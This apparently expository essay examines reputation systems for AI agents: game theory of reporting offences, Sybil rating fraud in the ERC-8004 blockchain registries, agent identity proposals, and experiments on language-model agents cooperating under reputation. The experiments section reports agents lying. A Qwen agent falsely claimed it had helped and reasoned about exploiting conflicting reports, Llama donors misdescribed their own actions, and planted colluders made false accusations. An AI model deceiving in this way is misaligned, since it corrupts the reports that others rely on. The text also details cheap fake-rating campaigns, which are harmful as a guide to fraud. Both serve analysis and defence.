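A victim may have a reason to keep quiet even if nobody can retaliate. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who each deal regularly with the other two. When two of them meet, each chooses how much effort to put in. If both put in effort *a*, each earns *a*. A partner who shirks while the other works earns *a* + *a*², so bigger projects are more tempting to cheat on.

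Let λ be the rate at which each pair meets and r the rate at which they discount the future. If only the victim punishes, an agent that shirks when the expected effort is a gains a² now and loses future cooperation worth aλ/r, so partners can sustain effort up to λ/r. When λ = r, this limit is 1. If everyone learned of every offence automatically and both of the offender's partners then shunned it forever, the limit would double to 2.

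In practice, Carol learns that Ann cheated Bob only if Bob tells her. Suppose the three aim for an effort of 1.25, the most Ann would sustain if she expected Bob to report her. Ann cheats Bob anyway, and Bob then meets Carol.

- If Bob tells Carol, both shun Ann permanently. They now have only each other to lose, so they can trust each other only up to an effort of 1. Bob gets 1 today and future cooperation worth another 1, for a total of 2.
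- If Bob says nothing, Carol still puts in 1.25. Bob can shirk and earn 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81.

Bob does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol himself. This problem is general. Ali and Miller prove that when a community permanently excludes offenders and relies on honest reports, its members never earn more than they would if each victim punished alone.

Temporary exclusion can restore the incentive to report. If Ann will eventually return, Bob still has two relationships to protect. If he cheated Carol, he would be excluded too and would have to wait for forgiveness before working with her or Ann. Ali and Miller show that some form of temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if people are patient enough or the community is large enough.

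Their model concerns regular partners who can adjust the size of their projects, and people in it can hide evidence but not forge it. Clark and colleagues' model, in which bad records are permanent, avoids the problem by updating every record automatically. Few real registers can do that. A payment log can show that 2 dollars changed hands, but not whether the file was junk. A buyer that will never meet the seller again has nothing to gain from filing a complaint, which takes effort.

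### One owner, many reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to distort a reputation system. AI agents already have a public reputation system on which researchers can measure this. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file describing what the agent does.
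- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
- The validation registry stores independent checks of an agent's work, such as the verdict of someone who has repeated the job and loses money if the verdict is wrong.

An early draft published by Ethereum required clients to get an agent's signed permission before rating it, and acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The version in use does not require permission. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, and an owner can evade that rule by opening another account.

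In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed a service. Nobody had yet launched the validation registry on any of the three chains.

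Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing each reviewer's first funds back to their source. Someone has to send a new account these funds because it needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees. The researchers flagged reviewers that shared a source, including across chains. They did not count smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, as shared sources.

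| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Rated agents that keep at least one rating | 1,312 | 954 | 3,770 |

Across the three chains, only 17.5 per cent of rated agents had any rating left after the flagged reviewers' ratings were removed. On Ethereum, most did, but the suspicious ratings there were concentrated on agents that offered a service. They affected 81 per cent of those agents and typically raised the score by about 16 points out of 100 where other ratings remained.

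A shared source of funds does not prove a shared owner, since a platform might pay the first fees of many unrelated customers. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, more cautiously calls the flagged groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". But the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. On BSC, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70.

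The method can also miss campaigns because it ignores smart contracts. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then became inactive.

Posting a fake rating costs almost nothing. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The registry accepts very large positive and negative numbers and averages them by default. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

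Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack but not Sybil attacks in general. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs only two more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and those two would cost about half a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that at least two thirds of agents on each chain could reach 90 with five or fewer added ratings of 100. A median would resist single extreme ratings better than an average, but an attacker who supplies most of the ratings controls the median too.

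The system also has few genuine ratings to offset the fake ones. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that about 95 per cent of registered agents had no ratings from clients, and that agents seldom rated each other. Agents do much of their business off the blockchain, so this could understate how much they deal with one another, but a stranger consulting the registry would see none of that business.

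### Making false ratings expensive

One remedy is to accept ratings only from paying clients. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a proof of payment but does not require one, and the registry does not check it. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, they flagged 92.6 per cent of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

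The study recommends that the registry require each review to be backed by a verified payment or task. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment the study looked for, so a strict check would exclude most current reviewers. The check would also be hard to apply at present. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a payment code, 668 led to a single escrow account shared by many agents, and the payment did not identify which agent had earned the money.

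An owner can also buy from its own agent through a second account and get the money back, minus any fees. If a marketplace kept 5 per cent of each 2-dollar dataset sale, a fake rating would cost 10 cents, about 37 times the present cost on Base. But a seller gains 1 dollar by sending a junk file instead of a proper dataset, enough to pay for ten fake ratings. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, either by giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more or by making reviewers put up money that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

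Charging for names would discourage agents from discarding them or creating Sybils. Friedman and Resnick show that if all players are alike, a suitable entry fee can replace newcomers' dues without losing efficiency, because the money can go back to the players. A fee works less well if players differ. In one of their examples, agents stay for ten periods on average, and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Deterring a rich player from cheating and buying a new name would take a fee of about 111. A poor player earns about 10 from honest trade over its stay, so it would never join.

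A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest agents, but someone must decide who forfeits it. The deposit should also grow with the number of trades an agent can make before the first complaint appears. A seller that can send junk files to 500 buyers in that time gains 500 dollars, so a smaller deposit would not deter it. Delaying payments until buyers have checked their files would reduce the deposit needed.

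*AgentValve* limits how much trust an attacker can gain through fake identities (Sybils), without charging for names. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and trust can reach a stranger only through a chain of these links. An attacker can create thousands of identities that vouch for each other, but together they can't draw on more trust than honest agents have extended to the group. An honest newcomer without connections faces the same limit, so it still has to find a way to earn its first links.

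### Names with an owner behind them

Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting influence per owner instead of per account. Shared funding is only a rough guide to ownership, and several organisations are working on more reliable ways to identify agents.

The most prominent identity system for agents is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, in November 2026. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) compares it to the domain name and certificate that identify a website. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a registration authority that checks that the applicant controls an internet domain, then issues two certificates for the agent. A public log records registrations so that other agents can check them. The specifications are still drafts.

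The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has received several competing proposals. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reported in September that an exploratory IETF session in July had not yet led to a working group. One proposal, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an accountable party, which others could trace even after the agent's domain changed hands. Under the Groundmark project's proposal, an identity service would confirm who operates an agent and disclose how it checked. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that the domain industry has a commercial interest in the outcome.

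Control of a domain is weaker evidence of identity than a verified legal owner. A new domain usually costs a few dollars, and its holder can create any number of names under it. An ANS name alone therefore works like a small entry fee. To stop owners from discarding or multiplying names, a market would also have to link each domain to a person or company and make it hard for that owner to return under a new domain. It would then have to decide whether a reputation belongs to the copy, the model or the operator.

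IETF participants are still debating what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a November session on the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. She adds that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* likewise lets applications decide what an agent may do.

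Several of the earlier problems would remain even if every agent's identity were verified. The eBay sellers who retaliated had lasting accounts and had made real sales. Bob would have the same reason to hide Ann's offence if everyone knew who Ann was. Separate companies could agree to praise each other's agents. An owner could sell a good name to a cheat. ERC-8004 makes this easy because its identity tokens are transferable, and an agent's ratings stay with the token. Buyers would need to see when a name had changed owners and discount its earlier record.

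Identifying agents can also reduce the privacy of the people they serve. Flanagan warns that if different services can link an agent's activities to one person, they could learn about that person's medical needs or job search. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to avoid this in 2001. An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for each market. It uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which prevents it from seeing the pseudonym. Nobody can then get a second certified name in the same market or connect the person's names across markets. A certified buyer could still leave a false rating, but only under one name in each market.

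## Do language-model agents cooperate on the strength of reputation?

Secure names and honest reports help only if agents act on them. The theory so far describes agents that follow a norm exactly or choose whatever benefits them most. A language-model agent instead reads a description of its situation and any record of its partner, then writes a decision. Only experiments can show how it treats a stranger with a bad record.

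### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test with groups of 12 agents, all using the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Donors could see how their recipient had recently behaved and chose how much to give, and recipients got twice that amount. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

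Small differences in generosity add up quickly in this game. The average agent would finish with about 19 units if every donor gave a tenth of its holdings, and about 394 if every donor gave half.

Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude groups became more cooperative over the generations and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders. The GPT-4o groups became less trusting and more averse to risk, and never established cooperation. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude groups did better. Groups using the same model could get very different results, depending on the strategies they started with.

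The design cannot show whether selection caused these changes. Only six strategies pass to the next generation, so one can spread by chance (drift). A model may also tend to favor certain changes when it writes a new strategy, regardless of what made the survivors rich. Selection may even have worked against generosity, because an agent that gives less than the others ends up richer unless they punish it. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs would help separate these explanations.

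Vallinder and Hughes also intended that no two agents would meet twice, to rule out direct reciprocity. This is hard to reconcile with their other rules, because if all 12 agents play every round and switch roles each time, each agent can only meet the six in the opposite role, and meets each of them about twice.

### Reputation against three alternatives

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting agents to cooperate, and had different models play one another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels.

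The agents played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.
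- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

Agents kept the same partners in the repetition condition. In the reputation condition, they met a random new partner each round and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. A richer version also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners. In both conditions, the researchers modelled an 80 per cent chance of another round by running 15 rounds and giving later ones less weight.

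The other two mechanisms, mediation and contracts, need someone to carry out an agreement. Under mediation, an agent can delegate its decision to a mediator that follows a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated. Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. Zero means they earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated.

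| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, richer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, simpler record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

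Reputation performed worst of the mechanisms in every game, and in the traveller's dilemma it did no better than having no mechanism. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated about 40 per cent of the time when they could consult a record and 77 per cent of the time with a fixed partner.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all reached at least 99 per cent. The researchers found no sensible way to simulate this for reputation, so it is unclear whether such switching would improve the results for reputation.

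### Why reputation did worse than repetition

Some of the defection began before any agent had a record. In the first round under reputation, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode in the public goods game and undercut its partner in the traveller's dilemma between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Agents that did so then carried a bad record into their next meetings.

The models also gave little reward for a good record. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If that pattern held in an open market, an agent would do better to discard its name after every honest trade than to keep it. Friedman and Resnick's newcomers pay dues to prevent this. However, agents lacked a history only in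 the first round, so the difference may instead reflect a general drop in cooperation after the models met a few defectors.

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. The models sometimes cited reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions, more than under any other mechanism. The researchers suggest that free riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors could undermine cooperation for everyone.

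The second suggestion fits the strategy used in the proof that cooperation is possible with the simpler record. Under that strategy, agents cooperate only if every outcome they can see was mutual cooperation. A victim of cheating therefore looks as bad as the cheat, and its next partners defect on it and get bad records too. Defection spreads through the records much as it does under a contagion strategy.

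In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. This is contrary to the theory, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable and give agents that take this into account more reason to cooperate.

### Did the richer record do harm?

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the additional history did more harm than good, and note that people also seem to prefer simple rules for judging reputations. The evidence is strongest in the trust game, where agents achieved 67 per cent of the possible gain with the simpler record and 43 per cent with the richer one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference disappears when the results are averaged over all five combinations of record length and chance of another round that the researchers tried. Agents earned an average of 1.44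 with either record.

This prisoner's dilemma has g = l = 1, like the dataset trade. In such a game, a first-order record, which shows only the partner's own actions, cannot give agents a strict incentive to treat good and bad partners differently. The simpler record appears to show more than that. To follow the equilibrium strategy, agents need to know whether both sides cooperated in each past round, and a sample history in the paper also lists each player's points. A cooperator who received 2 points must have met another cooperator, and one who received nothing was cheated. The simpler record is therefore probably second-order. If so, its results are consistent with the theory, since Clark and colleagues proved that a second-order record is enough for a strict equilibrium.

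The models had enough information and incentive to cooperate. A model that cheats gains 1 point but loses about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) if its partners defect for the three rounds in which they can see what it did. The problem was how the models used the record, or how they expected other models to use it.

### Public gossip in five tones

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents each other's opinions to read instead of a table of past actions. In its system, ALIGN, the recipient in a donation game posts a public message about the donor after each meeting. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes up to 150 words. Before deciding whether to help, a donor reads all earlier messages and its own memory of past meetings.

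Each group had nine agents using the same model, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each pair met once per game, for a total of 36 meetings, and each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times. The instructions described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main condition, the instructions also said that the game would go on indefinitely and that δ was 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with three other conditions. The first removed the gossip. The second lowered δ to 0.1, below the minimum of 0.2 (c/b) that cooperation requires in their model. In the third, agents knew when the game would end, which makes refusing best in the final round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A self-interested agent would not cooperate in the second or third condition. The table shows how often donors helped.

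| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
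| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

Gossip raised every model's cooperation rate, and the average rose from about 6 per cent to 86 per cent. GPT-4o mini cooperated at nearly the same rate whether or not cooperating was in its interest, so its 99 per cent cooperation rate is weak evidence about the effect of reputation. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini almost always cooperated when it was in their interest and almost never otherwise.

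Zhu and colleagues use this pattern to qualify earlier findings that reasoning makes models less cooperative. They argue that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives. DeepSeek's two modes give the cleanest comparison because they share the same underlying model. Reasoning raised its cooperation from 94 to 100 per cent when cooperating was advantageous, and lowered it from 27 to 0 per cent when δ was 0.1. The other models in the reasoning group fit this explanation less well. Kimi-K2, for example, helped about half the time even when δ was 0.1.

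The main instructions also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing this explanation lowered the average only from 86 to 83 per cent, but Gemini rose from 60 to 91 per cent and Llama fell from 94 to 58.

Cooperation depended less on the wording of the gossip than on whether it had an agreed meaning. When recipients could post only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, cooperation averaged 43 per cent. It rose to 77 per cent when all agents understood 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. Full messages added about nine percentage points, with almost all of the gain coming from Gemini, Llama, Kimi and Qwen. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini did as well with the agreed signals as with full messages.

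ALIGN also raised the share of high-quality goods in a market with six sellers and six buyers, from 20 to 68 per cent averaged over the eight models. Sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and only buyers posted reviews. As in the product-choice game, only the seller has a reason to cheat, so in theory a simple record of its past conduct is enough to sustain cooperation.

### Does private observation always lead to defection?

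Zhu and colleagues treat defection as the only rational choice without gossip. In Proposition 3.3, they state that if only the two partners see what the donor does, universal defection is the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in a game that never ends. Subgame perfection requires strategies to be in equilibrium from every point at which all players know what has happened so far. The proposition seems to contradict Kandori and Ellison, who proved that strangers who see only their own matches can sustain cooperation through contagion.

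According to the proof in the appendix, a donor's choice cannot affect its own future because the donor will never meet the same recipient again and everyone else's strategy depends only on public information. The first reason rules out direct retaliation, but the second rules out contagion only by assumption. A cheated recipient has seen the refusal and could refuse the next agent it meets, who could do the same. The game allows this, because agents act on what they observe and ALIGN agents remember their past meetings.

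The proof uses the rule that no pair meets twice only to rule out direct retaliation, but the rule has other effects. In a finite group, it forces the game to end. Nine agents form only 36 pairs, so agents who understood this could work backwards from the last meeting and would always defect. But the paper's result for games with a known end would then rule out cooperation even when agents can gossip. In an infinite population, the game can continue forever, and a chain of refusals will almost certainly never reach the agent that started it. Defection is then the only rational choice, though for a different reason from the one in the proof.

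The claim is too strong for a finite population whose members keep meeting at random. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version in which both partners choose at once, which is a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.25. Ellison's theorem covers that game for any even population of at least four, if players are patient enough and can meet again. It does not directly cover the version with one donor and one recipient. Defection also spreads more slowly in that version because only donors act, so the number of defectors grows from 2 to 3, 5 and 8 instead of doubling.

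The six models that never cooperated without gossip were therefore playing one of several equilibria that such a game can have, so their behaviour does not show that never cooperating is the only rational strategy.

The proof of the companion result, that gossip can sustain cooperation, also has a gap. In the strategy it uses, donors refuse to help anyone whom a past recipient has reported for defecting, and recipients always report truthfully. A donor who refuses to help a reported defector, as the strategy requires, is therefore reported too. Image scoring failed because of the same flaw. If agents ignore reports of such refusals, as under simple standing, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least c/b.

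### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted a message. The other agents criticised it and helped it less as reports accumulated. The researchers then added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The researchers' explanation is that capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted accusations that did not match it.

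Agents also made false reports when no liars had been planted. One Gemini agent publicly thanked a donor that had just refused to help it. A Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped and urged others not to help it. With nine agents and a high benefit from cooperation, most groups could withstand such mistakes.

Average cooperation fell from 86 to 58 per cent when donors could describe their own behaviour alongside the recipient's report, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. Cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama, from 73 to 22 per cent for Kimi and from 69 per cent to zero for Qwen. Llama donors told the truth about their own actions only 15 per cent of the time. DeepSeek in reasoning mode remained fully cooperative and honest, and o4-mini came close.

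In one example of this failure, a Qwen agent refused to help but claimed it had. It explained that it expected its partner to report the refusal truthfully, but that other agents might not know which of the two conflicting reports to believe, because nobody had any history in the first round. Real marketplaces usually let sellers answer a complaint, so this test may be closer to practice than the main one.

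### Why the two main experiments disagree

Agents cooperated 86 per cent of the time on average under ALIGN and about 40 per cent of the time with a record in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. The experiments differ in many ways besides the gossip in ALIGN, so this comparison doesn't show that gossip caused the difference.

| | CoopEval, prisoner's dilemma | ALIGN, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, g | 1 | 0.25 |
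| Discount factor, δ | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Agents in a group | Different models | One model |
| Information about a partner | Results of recent rounds | All public messages |

The temptation to cheat, relative to the value of cooperation, was four times as large in CoopEval as in ALIGN, and future payoffs counted for less. ALIGN agents also played only with copies of themselves, so they had more reason to expect others to interpret a message as they did. They were told that a message about the donor's action would be permanent and might affect how others treated the donor later. Neither study tested these features one at a time, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference in results comes from the gossip.

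### Judges, networks and trained agents

For gossip or records to work, agents must also agree on what counts as bad behaviour. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* asked 21 language models to judge people who had helped or refused someone. The models largely agreed when the recipient had a good reputation, but their judgements of actions towards recipients with bad reputations varied between models and even within the same model. Image scoring, simple standing and stern judging differ on those cases, and disagreement about them destroys cooperation under private assessment. Instructions that stated a goal shifted the models' judgements, as Wei and colleagues later found for groups of three.

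Ren and colleagues built RepuNet in 2025 to let language-model agents choose their partners. The agents update reputation scores from their own encounters and from gossip, then use the scores to decide whether to keep a connection. In theory, leaving a cheat is safer than defecting against it, because leaving need not damage the punisher's own reputation. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated exploitative ones. Zhu and colleagues object that the system began with some altruistic agents, so it does not show that purely self-interested agents would come to cooperate.

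Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train agents that start with no knowledge of language or human customs and learn from rewards. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained such agents in a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, played in groups whose members changed at random every round. Each agent formed an opinion between −1 and 1 of those it observed, then averaged it with the opinions of its neighbours. A setting called the broadcast radius determined whether opinions stayed private, reached nearby agents or reached everyone.

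How widely the opinions spread affected how much the agents cooperated. This was also true in Harvest, a simulated orchard where apples stop growing back if agents pick an area bare. Agents there can temporarily remove one another from play, and in earlier work agents learned to preserve the orchard by excluding competitors. Agents with shared reputations earned more and behaved more peacefully.

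Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about indirect reciprocity. First, Wu and Silva made an agent's reputation part of its reward, so agents had a reason to want a good reputation even if nobody treated them better for it. In the theory, a good reputation is valuable only because of how others respond to it. Second, averaging agents' opinions dilutes information that few of them have. If one agent in ten sees a defection and the other nine have no opinion, the shared opinion moves only a tenth as far as the witness's own. With Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklists, a defector stays on the list however few agents saw the defection.

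### What groups of this size can show

The groups of language-model agents described here were tiny compared with the populations in the theory. ALIGN used nine agents in the donation game and five in the prisoner's dilemma, and Vallinder and Hughes used 12. A sample history from CoopEval mentions an agent numbered 10, which suggests groups of at least ten.

Small groups can still show how a model responds to a record. An agent that looks up a stranger in a market of a million might read much the same text, such as a few past trades or comments, as an agent in a group of ten. If models do not reward a good record in the small group, there is no reason to expect them to do so in the large one, so CoopEval's results are a warning for markets of any size.

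It is less safe to assume that successes will carry over to large populations. The ALIGN experiments did not test how news travels, because every message reached every agent at once. An agent read at most 35 earlier messages, but if a million agents each had eight meetings, the log would hold four million. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the text short by retrieving only the messages about the current partner. But to judge whether to trust a message, an agent would also have to look up whoever wrote it, and they did not test this.

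A committed defector is also much easier to notice among nine agents than in a large anonymous market. Agents in these experiments kept their names throughout each game, so a defector could not return as a newcomer.

The experiments also did not test contagion fairly. ALIGN's condition without gossip comes closest, since agents knew only what had happened in their own meetings. But each agent was a donor only four times and never met the same partner twice, so refusals that spread through the population had little chance of coming back to the agent that started them.

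Agents that never refuse to help in a small test could still refuse often enough to matter in a large population. DeepSeek in reasoning mode chose to help in all 180 of its decisions, over five games of 36 meetings each. If those decisions are treated as independent, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the agents were copies of one model that read the same messages. In a market with a million donors each round, a refusal rate of 1.7 per cent would mean 17,000 refusals per round, each of which other agents would have to judge.

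## What changes when a large population consists of AI systems?

The theory of community enforcement mostly assumes that each player has its own faults, identity and future payoffs. Copies of one AI model can share all three. Nobody has tested the theorems on a large population of AI agents, so claims about how they apply to one are inferences.

### When copies fail together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model share strategies and biases, and that several can fail at once on the same input. This matters because Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem on anonymous players rules out cooperation in a large population only if the number of committed defectors is hard to predict.

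Suppose a million anonymous agents trade datasets. Model A runs 900,000 of them and model B runs the rest, and no agent knows which model runs its partner. Each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes all its copies defect in every trade. The number of committed defectors must then be 0, 100,000, 900,000 or 1,000,000.

In the proof, an ordinary agent can defect in every trade because one extra defector looks like normal variation. Here, an extra defector would bring the number of defectors to 1, 100,001 or 900,001, none of which can otherwise occur, so the proof fails. Its upper limit on the average payoff rises to 2, which rules nothing out because full cooperation gives an average of 1.

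There is a 98 per cent chance that neither model has the fault. In that case, no agent defects unless one deviates first, and patient agents can deter deviations with Ellison's version of contagion. If each agent instead had its own 1 per cent chance of the fault, about 10,000 would defect and the market would almost never be free of defectors. Correlation between agents' faults leaves the average number of defectors unchanged but concentrates them in rare episodes when a tenth or more of the market starts defecting at once.

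If only model B has the fault, cooperation might still survive in principle. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that very patient players could each earn about 1 − n(1 + l)/(N − 1), which is 0.8 here, if they know that exactly n of the N players are committed defectors. But the agents would have to distinguish a population with 100,001 defectors from one with 100,000. An agent relying on its own trades alone would need about 90 billion of them before the difference was as large as the random variation in its sample.

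The theorem applies again if copies can also develop faults independently, perhaps because an operator gave one of them a bad instruction. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of such a fault, about 1,000 agents, give or take 32, defect even when both models are sound, and one more would go unnoticed. The limit on ordinary agents' average payoff then falls to about 2.5 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Adding more models would not have this effect by itself. With 100 models of 10,000 copies each and no individual faults, the number of defectors is always a multiple of 10,000, so one extra defector would still be noticed.

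Real models fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that agents' errors on forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula a million copies would be equivalent to about 1.5. Buying models from several developers may not reduce the correlation much. In a study of financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

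These figures are only a rough guide, because a wrong forecast is different from a commitment to cheat. But even a correlation of 0.68 leaves plenty of individual variation, and in the example one stray defector per thousand agents was enough to make the theorem apply again. A real population could well have both enough stray defectors to ruin anonymous enforcement and an occasional fault that affects everyone.

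Similarity might also make enforcement unnecessary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes an argument by some decision theorists that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because its partner will probably make the same choice. Suppose an agent's partner is a copy with probability s, and copies always choose alike. In the donation game, helping costs an agent that reasons this way c and raises the benefit it expects to receive by sb, so it helps when s > c/b. In the dataset trade, s must exceed one half, so copies of model A would cooperate and copies of model B would not.

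The argument is contentious because an agent's choice does not cause its partner's, so an agent that considers only the effects of its own choice would still defect. Current models also do not reliably reason as the argument requires. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, six of the eight models never helped copies of themselves when there was no gossip.

### Whose reputation is it?

When an agent sends a junk file, buyers could hold it against the running copy, the model version or the operator that deployed it. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains that a group's reputation matters only when people can partly observe what individual members did. Members have no reason to protect the group's reputation if nobody can observe their behavior, and that reputation adds nothing if everyone can observe it perfectly.

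Keeping a separate record for each running copy of an AI system lets buyers avoid one faulty copy without shunning the others. The record deters a copy from cheating only if that copy will make more trades, or if whoever controls it cares about its reputation.

Keeping one record per model version lets operators free-ride on each other's reputations. Suppose 1,000 operators use the same model equally and buyers see only its average record. An operator that cheats keeps the whole gain but bears only about a thousandth of the loss. In the dataset trade, it would need a δ of about 0.999 to stay honest, compared with 0.5 if it had its own record. Buyers could restore the deterrent by refusing the whole model after a single bad trade, but then one operator's cheating, or even an honest mistake, would punish the other 999.

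An intermediate threshold might work better. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, simulated players who approve of a group if a large enough share of its members have good reputations. Moderate thresholds produced the most cooperation. When groups needed 90 per cent good members, observers using any of the norms L3 to L6 rated more than 70 per cent of unconditional defectors as good, because those norms give a bad player a good reputation for refusing to cooperate with a bad group. The groups formed anew each round, so the result only suggests what might happen with a model version that keeps its name.

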